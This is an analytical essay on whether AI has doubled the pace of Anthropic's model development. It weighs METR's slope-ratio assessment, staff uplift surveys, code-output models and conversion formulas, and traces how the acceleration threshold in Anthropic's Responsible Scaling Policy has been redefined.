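In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one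 of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because nobody can measure these quantities precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

The system cards that followed were carefully worded and did not rule out an acceleration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's ability to speed up internal research as "in line with current trends". If the trend has become steeper, a model can be in line with it and still be part of an acceleration. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". A lab that had doubled its pace could truthfully write the same if AI was responsible for only part of the doubling.

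*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives two more of Anthropic's numbers, one from the Opus 5.5 card and one from the card for a model in Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line.

| Source | Estimate | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview card, April | 1.86 to 4.3 | Slope ratio, depending on the breakpoint |
| Private risk report, August | Just below 2 | Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up |
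| METR's calculation from that report | 1.97 | Acceleration implied by one indicator |
| Opus 5.5 card, September | At least 1.5 | Speed-up |
| Haiku card | About 1.7 | Slope ratio before METR added recent internal models |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 | Slope ratio with those models included |

The rows do not all show the same quantity, so the table is not a time series. The drop from the April values to 1.7 does not necessarily mean that progress slowed, because the high values came from late breakpoints and a single model.

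### METR's assessment

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

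Mowshowitz quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. METR's staff saw metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute for each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up from AI, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny lists the figures behind that judgement:

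| Estimate | Acceleration | What the range allows for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main slope ratio on the AECI | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Statistical error under one method |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 | Choice of method |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

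A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the old pace. The 95% interval alone makes this result look more certain than it is, because it doesn't account for the choice of method. Some reasonable choices give a ratio as low as 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration. METR's own lower figure is 1.3, perhaps because the other evidence pointed to a clearer acceleration.

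METR's staff do not seem to have been seeking this result, since Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

The restriction to well-specified tasks is more serious. AECI scores come from benchmarks, which mostly have checkable answers, and METR considers the link between these scores and wider real-world ability uncertain. The rate of progress may have doubled on benchmarks but risen less elsewhere, as the flat WeirdML trend suggested for an earlier acceleration.

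### The pace between March 2024 and October 2025

The slope ratio measures acceleration relative to a no-AI baseline only if Anthropic would have kept its earlier pace without AI. There are reasons to think the earlier pace was faster than the no-AI pace would have been, and others to think it was slower.

Anthropic's researchers already used AI during the baseline period, which makes the ratio too low. Based on the *AI 2027* panel's figures, AI raised Anthropic's average pace during that period by roughly 10%, so a ratio of 1.9 becomes about 2.1 relative to the same period without AI. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

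The arrival of reasoning models may also make the ratio too low. The first of these models, which Epoch AI links to the industry's faster pace since 2024, came out about six months into METR's baseline period. If Anthropic got a one-off gain from the new method during the baseline period, its old slope includes progress that it could not have repeated.

But Anthropic may have got most of the benefit later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at the public index one lab at a time. The 2024 speed-up came mainly from OpenAI, which pulled ahead and for a while set nearly all the records. Anthropic's trend steepens only in late 2025, by about the same factor of 2, and this is visible without the AECI or any internal models.

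Neither company sped up twice, so neither shows a fourfold pace. nostalgebraist asks why the bend in Anthropic's progress should not be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. If it is, Anthropic's pace would have risen in late 2025 without any help from AI. In that case, METR's baseline is much too low, and most of the 1.9-fold increase did not come from AI doing research.

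Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so only about the last eight months of the baseline period came after it. That timing is consistent with reinforcement learning arriving late, but it also means Anthropic had been using the method for some time before its trend steepened. The explanation works only if the gains came from a later increase in scale, and the public doesn't know how much reinforcement learning Anthropic did in each period.

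According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for why the ratio is 1.4 for all developers but 1.9 for Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated. If its old pace was faster than they suggest, its true acceleration is nearer 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The rivals' scores would then exaggerate the industry's earlier progress, and 1.9 would be the better figure for Anthropic.

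The bend in OpenAI's trend suggests a third explanation. A trend fitted to all developers' models already includes OpenAI's faster progress from 2024 and 2025, so its earlier slope is steeper and the later acceleration looks smaller. If so, both numbers are correct, and Anthropic did speed up by a factor of 1.9 compared with its own past, but partly by catching up with a change that had already happened elsewhere.

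### What the unreleased models add

The ratio rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included recent models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz argues that these unreleased models also rule out the possibility that Anthropic's score jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and rose at the same pace before and after, because they score too far above that trend. The public models alone would not rule this out.

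If Anthropic had kept its old pace of 13.6 points a year and made a single jump of 5.8 points, it would have gained roughly 19.4 points between October 2025 and October 2026. That is about 1.4 times the old pace, just below METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A jump without a later change of pace is therefore hard to reconcile with the main estimate, although it fits some of METR's alternative analyses.

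A jump combined with a smaller change of pace fits METR's chart well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart with different trend lines. One version has a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Another starts the steeper line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the new model, and the slope rises by a factor of 1.69. These lines were fitted by eye and software to a published chart with wide error bars around every point, but they show that "twice as fast" may combine one large jump with a pace increase of about two thirds.

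The extra models are also not entirely independent evidence. Two of them have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points differently, so dprkay infers that they are different versions of the same underlying models. At the recent trend of about 29 points a year, that difference equals about three weeks of progress.

Unreleased models can also bias a slope ratio. Labs finish models some time before releasing them, so if a chart uses internal dates for recent models and release dates for older ones, the recent models appear too early and the second line is too steep. Suppose a lab gained 25 points in 12 months by internal dates, or in 14 months by release dates. Its recent slope is 25 points a year with internal dates and about 21 with release dates. A fair comparison uses internal models and internal dates for both periods.

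Even so, leaving out the internal models would be worse. Anthropic's researchers had the most help from AI when building them, and public scores would reflect that work only months later.

### One large training run

Anthropic attributed the bend in its April trend to advances by its human researchers, not to AI, according to *Overview*. It also argued that if AI had contributed, an earlier model would have been responsible, because the research behind Mythos Preview came before the model. That argument is relevant to the risk from Mythos Preview, the subject of the card, but not to whether AI had sped up the company, since help from an earlier Claude model would also count.

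If the fourfold productivity gain in the same card is treated as serial labor acceleration, Greenblatt's conversion implies that overall capability would improve about 1.75 times as fast. Help from Mythos Preview on that scale couldn't have caused the jump in April, but it should have shown up in the models of the following summer and autumn. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt did not take the fourfold figure at face value and expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR's estimate was much closer to 1.75x, though that alone doesn't show that AI was the cause.

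The jump could also have come from one large training run, a possibility Todd raised. Mythos Preview belonged to a new family of models above Opus, and a lab that trains a much larger model can gain several points at once without better research. Opus 4.7, a smaller model, returned to the old line, as one would expect if the jump came from size. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because it expected a substantial increase in training compute, with large returns.

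METR, which had the compute figures, disagrees and is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. dprkay points out that METR could be ruling out compute as the cause of the steeper slope alone, or of both the slope and the jump. Under the second reading, Mythos Preview used about as much compute as the longer trend predicted, and its low-scoring successor Opus 4.7 used less. The second reading seems more natural because METR's statement concerns the acceleration as a whole and its trend contains no separate jump. But only someone who has the training compute for each model could confirm it.

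METR's statement is about training compute, not compute for experiments, so it does not rebut Tadepalli's argument that more research compute explains a large part of Anthropic's acceleration.

If training compute grew no faster than before, better research must account for the whole doubling. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's algorithmic gains would have had to come 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If experiment compute and labour matter about equally, and experiment compute also grew no faster than before, effective labour would have had to rise by roughly the square of that. Cotra uses a range of 4 to 9 times, and suggests that the present figure might be about 10 because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. To cause the doubling on its own, AI would have to supply that entire increase. Any contribution from hiring, experiment compute or new training methods lowers the amount required.

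### How much was due to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks that other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

The timing makes this plausible. Models that Anthropic released in late 2025 could not have caused a bend that began that October, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model, and their work takes months more to reach a finished model. If AI caused the bend, it must have been through earlier models, but METR's first trial had found that AI slowed programmers down in early 2025. By mid-2026, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code.

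An acceleration that is still going after a year could come from a new training method. After 2024, for example, the best reasoning models improved along a straight line for almost two years, at a faster pace than the models before them. Anthropic's faster pace could last just as long for the same reason. Distinguishing this explanation from another cause would require evidence from inside the company about which improvements produced the gains and whether people or AI found them.

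Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that the speed-up came partly from greater research effort and partly from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. He also notes that a sceptic about AI's role can't simply dismiss the acceleration, because if the pace has doubled and AI did not supply the extra effort, each unit of research effort must have become more productive than he had thought.

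Anthropic's researchers did not all give the same explanation. Of the 11 that dprkay counts as quoted in METR's report, two mentioned hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. METR's 80% is therefore a judgement about conflicting accounts as well as numbers.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life" that could lead to such contributions soon. This finding doesn't contradict the 80% figure, because AI can greatly speed up work that people still direct.

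The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, and it still has to be converted into an acceleration factor. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, the increase is 1, and AI caused 0.8 of it. Without AI, Anthropic would now be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes it 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. One could instead divide the doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Both round to the 1.7 in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project derives AI's contribution from METR's numbers.

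The result depends as much on the share as on the slope ratio. This table uses the first of the two calculations:

| Overall acceleration | Half due to AI | 80% due to AI | All due to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |

These factors are calculated as if AI contributed nothing to the old pace. If AI had already added 10% to it, the central value would rise from about 1.7 to 1.8. Both values are below 2, so METR's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's September statement that it saw no sustained doubling due to AI. This doesn't settle whether the company's policy threshold requires more than such a doubling.

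### Evidence that readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say when they depended on redacted information.

According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are the records most likely to show whether AI caused the acceleration. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report either, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. The public report also has no separate figures for each stage of training. Readers can therefore examine the slope ratio, redraw its lines and dispute its baseline,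 but they cannot verify the 80% figure.

Experts with the full evidence might also disagree about the claim. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities research, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

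One of the Anthropic researchers quoted in the report named a preferred explanation for the acceleration. The public version, which dprkay quotes, replaces it with "[redacted non-AI factor]". METR knows what the factor is and presumably allowed for it in the 20% that it does not attribute to AI, but outsiders can't judge whether 20% is enough.

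## Building the baseline from researchers' estimates and code output

METR's slope ratio is calculated from finished models, and readers have to assume AI's share of the acceleration. We can also estimate how much more staff get done with AI, and then how much that should speed up progress. This doesn't require an earlier trend in capabilities, but it does require knowing how much the same people would get done without AI. Surveys ask researchers to imagine that, while for code, companies have records from before AI could write much of it.

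### Asking researchers to imagine the baseline

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The estimate concerned the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so in principle it leaves out extra work such as dashboards that nobody would have built by hand. Anthropic found the answer plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's subtleties.

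Answers like these have risen quickly. In an earlier Anthropic survey, when Claude Opus 4 was the company's most capable model, staff reported a productivity gain of only 50% and said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. The company's surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

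The wording of the question may matter too, since the median answers in METR's survey were 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed when they reported a fourfold gain, and speed and value differ by the same proportion at Anthropic, the gain in value would be between 1.9x and 2.7x.

METR had several reasons to doubt even the lower answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual views on it. METR also examined the seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. Two had public results from their work, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more. In a fifth case, agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information about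 the other two.

METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they corrected for earlier findings that people overestimate AI's help. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

In a similar case at Anthropic, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions in their first weeks of using it. According to the model's system card, the company followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. For some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

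METR recommends instead asking managers and people who study productivity at the company. In the post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt prefers to ask employees who understand the different notions of uplift in detail, even if they are not a representative sample. Greenblatt suspected in April that such employees would give an answer closer to 1.5x than 4x, and made a low-confidence guess of 1.55x for serial labor acceleration.

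METR has also tried using a language model instead of people to make these estimates. It gave the model 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven METR staff and had it estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing those estimates by the time the staff spent gave time savings of about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds.

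### What the early-2025 trial can still show

The best evidence on whether people can judge their own speed-up comes from METR's first randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The developers worked on large, mature projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

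| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers had just done similar work with and without AI, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. The experts knew how the trial worked and could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, but they were further off than the developers. Anthropic's staff in 2026 had a harder comparison to make than the developers did, since many of them had not worked without AI for a long time.

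The trial could be used to correct today's surveys in more than one way, and the results differ. The developers thought a task took 0.8 times as long with AI when it took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's 4x by 1.5 gives 2.7x. The same error can also be measured as a difference of 39 percentage points of the time a task takes without AI. A fourfold speed-up means 75% less time, and subtracting 39 points leaves 36% less time, or a speed-up of 1.6x. The trial doesn't show which correction is better. The error may also have changed since then, as people have become more experienced with AI and now run several agents at once.

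The 19% slowdown should not be used as an estimate for today's tools. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the result did not rule out gains in other settings, or from later models in the same setting. METR's second trial suggested a speedup for the returning developers.

The trial still gives reason to be wary of self-reports. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That is close to the 1.25x speed-up that developers in the trial felt at the time, when the measured effect was a slowdown. The comparison is loose because the two groups did different work, but a year's hindsight doesn't seem to have made people more sceptical.

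The trial also recorded how much code the developers wrote, which helps with a different method.

### Eight times as much code

Code merged into Anthropic's codebase per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The four flat years make the no-AI baseline unusually easy to extend, because there is little reason to think engineers in 2026 would have merged much more code without AI than engineers did before. But this baseline measures only code output, and Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

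Kwa tried in July 2026 to work out what the increase implies for research. The analysis starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard equation in economics for output that needs more than one input:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Under this equation, it is best for them to keep dividing their time in the same way even after coding gets faster. If AI helps only with code, the amount of other work stays the same and research output grows by

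U = M^β

where M is the growth in code and U is the researcher's uplift, which corresponds to serial labor acceleration. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people find reasonable when asked. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83. The engineer who divided the day between documents and pull requests followed the same rule. Pull requests became five times as fast, and the value of the day's work rose by √5, or 2.24.

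The result depends a good deal on β. The uplift is 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding and 3.5 if they spent 60%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty here and thinks a more thorough analysis should vary β.

### Why substitution barely matters

A Cobb-Douglas function also assumes a particular answer to how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code and other work are like left and right shoes, more code is of little use by itself. If they are like butter and margarine, a researcher can use more of one and less of the other. Kwa tests both possibilities with a more general equation:

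research output = [β × code^ρ + (1−β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is low for shoes and high for butter and margarine. At σ = 1, the equation becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. If researchers divide their time in the best way, and AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, then

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Setting M to 8 and choosing σ determines both g and U.

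| σ | Output per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |

In the top row, code is worth little without other work, so researchers move most of their hours out of coding. Code output still rose eightfold, so each remaining hour of coding must have become 23 times as productive. The researchers gain mainly from the time this frees for everything else. In the bottom row, code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers spend most of their time on it. Part of the eightfold increase then comes from longer hours of coding, so the tools must be less powerful than they looked.

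The two effects nearly cancel because 8 is close to e², or about 7.4. For values of σ near 1, changing σ alters the logarithm of the uplift by approximately

β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ−1)

The bracketed term is zero when ln M is 2, so at M = 7.4 a small change in σ makes no difference to the uplift. This robustness is a coincidence and could disappear as code output grows. If Anthropic's engineers produced 20 times as much code as they used to, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2.

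The record also rules out the extreme case where every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If researchers originally split their time equally between the two, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code. Kwa considers σ below 0.5 unlikely, because coding would have to be more than 23 times as fast and take up less than 17% of researchers' time.

### When eight times the code is worth less

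The estimate so far counts every line of code equally, but AI probably speeds up routine, low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, where mistakes do more damage, and low-stakes code tends to be worth less. Kwa assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI makes low-stakes coding eight times as fast, it makes high-stakes coding twice as fast. The uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how much of researchers' coding was low-stakes before AI.

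AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed task when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code also became 1.83 times as long for the same work, the growth in code after correcting for length would be 4.4-fold, and the uplift would be between 1.8 and 2.1 after also allowing for high-stakes code.

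Kwa doubts that verbosity is much worse than that. AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much more verbose than the ones in use then, so most of the later rise from 2.5 to 8 should be additional code. But Kwa admits that verbosity could get worse if engineers now merge code faster than they can read it, because nobody may be trimming it.

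Some of the extra code does little for research. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Suppose half of Anthropic's new code were of this kind and worth a tenth as much as ordinary code. The eightfold increase would then be equivalent to a 4.4-fold increase in ordinary code, and the uplift in the simple model would be 2.1. If all the code were also 1.83 times as long as it needed to be, the uplift would be 1.55, the same as Greenblatt's April guess.

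That example may discount the code twice, because the equations already assume that additional code is worth less and less. A further discount makes sense only if researchers produce more of this code than is best for their research. They may well do so, since building things with an agent can be more fun than deciding which experiment to run.

The average also depends on whom Anthropic counts, which is everyone who has written code for the company in the past twelve months. Suppose 50 regular contributors each merge 100 lines a day and 50 occasional ones each merge 10, for an average of 55. If the occasional contributors stop and eventually drop out of the count, the average rises to 100 although nobody is writing more code. Kwa thinks a large change of this kind is unlikely. If AI has instead led salespeople to start coding, they could pull the average down and hide some of the gain.

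Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x, and that about 2.5x is a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. If AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model would give a higher figure of 3.2x.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Greenblatt's conversion from labour to progress, in the Redwood Research post, has two steps. The first gives the speed-up in algorithmic progress:

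speed-up of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labor here means serial labor acceleration. The exponents add up to 1, so making everyone four times as fast and giving them four times the experiment compute would make research four times as fast. If everyone becomes four times as fast but experiment compute stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.14.

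For the second step, Greenblatt assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one third from scaling up training compute:

overall speed-up = (2/3 × 2.15) + (1/3 × 1) ≈ 1.75

To double overall progress, algorithmic progress would have to become 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour acceleration of about 5.3.

Kwa applies only the first step, which converts an uplift of 2.83x into a 1.77x speedup in research and development. By the same calculation, doubling the speed of research and development takes an uplift of 3.5x. With the second step included, an uplift of 2.83x makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

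Anthropic did its own conversion in April and got a very different answer. Its staff reported an uplift of about 4x, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would require one "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40x. Using Greenblatt's numbers, a 40x uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x for a doubling.

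Anthropic did not publish the elasticity behind its estimate, but the other numbers imply one. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress and a 40-fold uplift only doubles the total, the exponent on labour must be about 0.25. Greenblatt regards 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible alternatives to 0.55, so Anthropic's implied figure is just below that range.

| Exponent on labour | Overall speed-up from 4x labour | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress |
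| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7× |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 5.3× |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21× |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 39× |

Someone who accepts the poll's 4x could therefore conclude either that AI had already doubled Anthropic's progress or that it had increased it by less than a third. Greenblatt also mentions that, if the poll mostly captured a general impression, Anthropic's statement may have meant that progress would double once staff reported 40x on the same loose scale.

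### Working backwards from doubled progress

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled makes it possible to work backwards from faster progress to the labour uplift. Cotra did this and first estimated an uplift of 4x to 9x. That range is the square of a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress, because Cotra's exponent on labour is 0.5. Cotra now estimates about 10x, to allow for easier discoveries running out sooner, but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

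The size of this last adjustment can be illustrated with the lab whose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year. Suppose that its staff and experiment compute keep growing fast enough to maintain the old pace, and that AI supplies everything beyond that. The required uplift depends on r, the return to research:

| Algorithmic progress compared with the old pace | Uplift needed at the start | After six months, if r is 2 | After six months, if r is 1 |
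| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times as fast | 4× | 7× | 12× |
| 2.5 times as fast | 6× | 14× | 32× |

Cotra's 10x is within this range, but so are figures several times larger. The top row is closer to METR's own view, because if AI caused 80% of the doubling, it sped up algorithmic progress by about 2x rather than 2.5x.

After a full year at the faster of the two paces, with r at 1, the lab would need an uplift of almost 170x. Nobody at Anthropic seems to report an uplift anywhere near that. Either research does not get harder that quickly, or AI caused much less of the acceleration when it began in late 2025, as METR believes.

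Cotra compares the 10x estimate with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say that the company's internal models now give them an uplift of about 12x. Neither figure is reliable enough for the close match to carry much weight. It is unclear what question the staff were answering, and a 10x serial uplift is an extreme claim. Cotra describes it as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, thinking, reading and talking ten times as fast.

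### How far the two routes agree

Converting the staff estimates with Greenblatt's weights puts them on the same scale as METR's result. The estimates come from different months, so some of the increase down the table may be real.

| Estimate | Labour uplift | Implied speed-up of overall progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt's guess, April | 1.55× | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate for coding agents, second quarter | 2.5× | 1.4 |
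| Anthropic's staff poll, March | 4× | 1.75 |
| Informal staff reports, autumn | 12× | 2.9 |

METR's estimate of AI's contribution, about 1.7, is close to the figure from the March poll. The two aren't directly comparable, because the poll is about Mythos Preview in the spring and METR's estimate is about progress up to October. The autumn reports are closer in time to METR's estimate and imply nearly a tripling. They fit that estimate only if people exaggerate, research has become harder, or labour counts for less than Greenblatt assumes.

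Each of those explanations can account for the whole gap by itself. Dividing 12x by the factor of 1.5 from the early-2025 trial leaves 8x, which is still too high, but a larger exaggeration would be enough. Diminishing returns can also explain the gap, as Cotra's calculation shows, and so can an exponent of about 0.28 on labour, which is close to the one implied by Anthropic's April statement. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, although they imply very different speedups from a further gain in labour.

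Although their calculations start from different points, Greenblatt, Kwa and Cotra also all combine labour and experiment compute in nearly the same way, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling. But an error in the exponent would not cancel out. If labour matters less than they think, the forward calculation overstates the gain in progress and the backward calculation understates the uplift needed to produce it. A reliable measure of labour uplift would therefore test the shared formula, but self-reports are too imprecise for that.

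The underlying data are more independent. Code counts, staff polls and benchmark scores can go wrong for different reasons, yet all rose sharply between late 2025 and mid-2026, so it is hard to believe that AI is contributing almost nothing. But the benchmark scores alone do not show how much of the acceleration AI caused. To judge that, METR also had its interviews with staff and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up. If those shaped METR's 80% estimate, the backward calculation already includes some of the staff judgements it appears to confirm.

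## Baselines written into safety policies

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic has promised further precautions once the pace of progress doubles. It therefore matters a good deal to the company whether AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 or 2. Anthropic first defined the doubling in March 2025 and has reworded the definition three times since, changing the baseline in the last two versions.

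The consequences of crossing the threshold have changed too. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), a model that crossed it would have needed security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic would also have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

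Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists protection against states among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for problems, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

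### A thousandfold in one year

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. The upper threshold, "dramatic acceleration", would be met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Either observed or projected growth would count.

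Anthropic estimated the average growth from three factors:

4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithmic efficiency) × 3 (improvements after pre-training) ≈ 35-fold a year

Growing 35-fold a year for two years gives 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The first two factors came from Epoch AI's research, but the third, for improvements after pre-training, was an informal estimate. If it had been 2-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the baseline would have been about 24-fold and the trigger about 550-fold. At 5-fold, they would have been 59-fold and nearly 3,500-fold.

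Part of such an error cancels out if Anthropic measures the new year in the same way as the old ones, but not if it compares the new year with a fixed figure of 1,000. The rounding also matters a little, since 1,000-fold growth is only 1.94 times the old pace on a logarithmic scale.

This definition did not mention causes, although Anthropic called the threshold an ability "to cause" acceleration. A rival that bought chips fast enough could have crossed the threshold without help from AI. Anthropic could also have doubled its own pace without crossing it, as long as another company had the world's best model and progressed at the usual rate.

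### From fixed years to an expected rate

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a new model had crossed the lower threshold, and that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the entry-level researcher threshold. It kept the doubling threshold but shortened the definition to the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

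The threshold kept the same years but dropped the figures of 35 and 1,000. It also dropped effective compute, which left "AI progress" without a unit. The threshold now concerned what a particular model could do, so applying it would require estimating progress both with and without that model.

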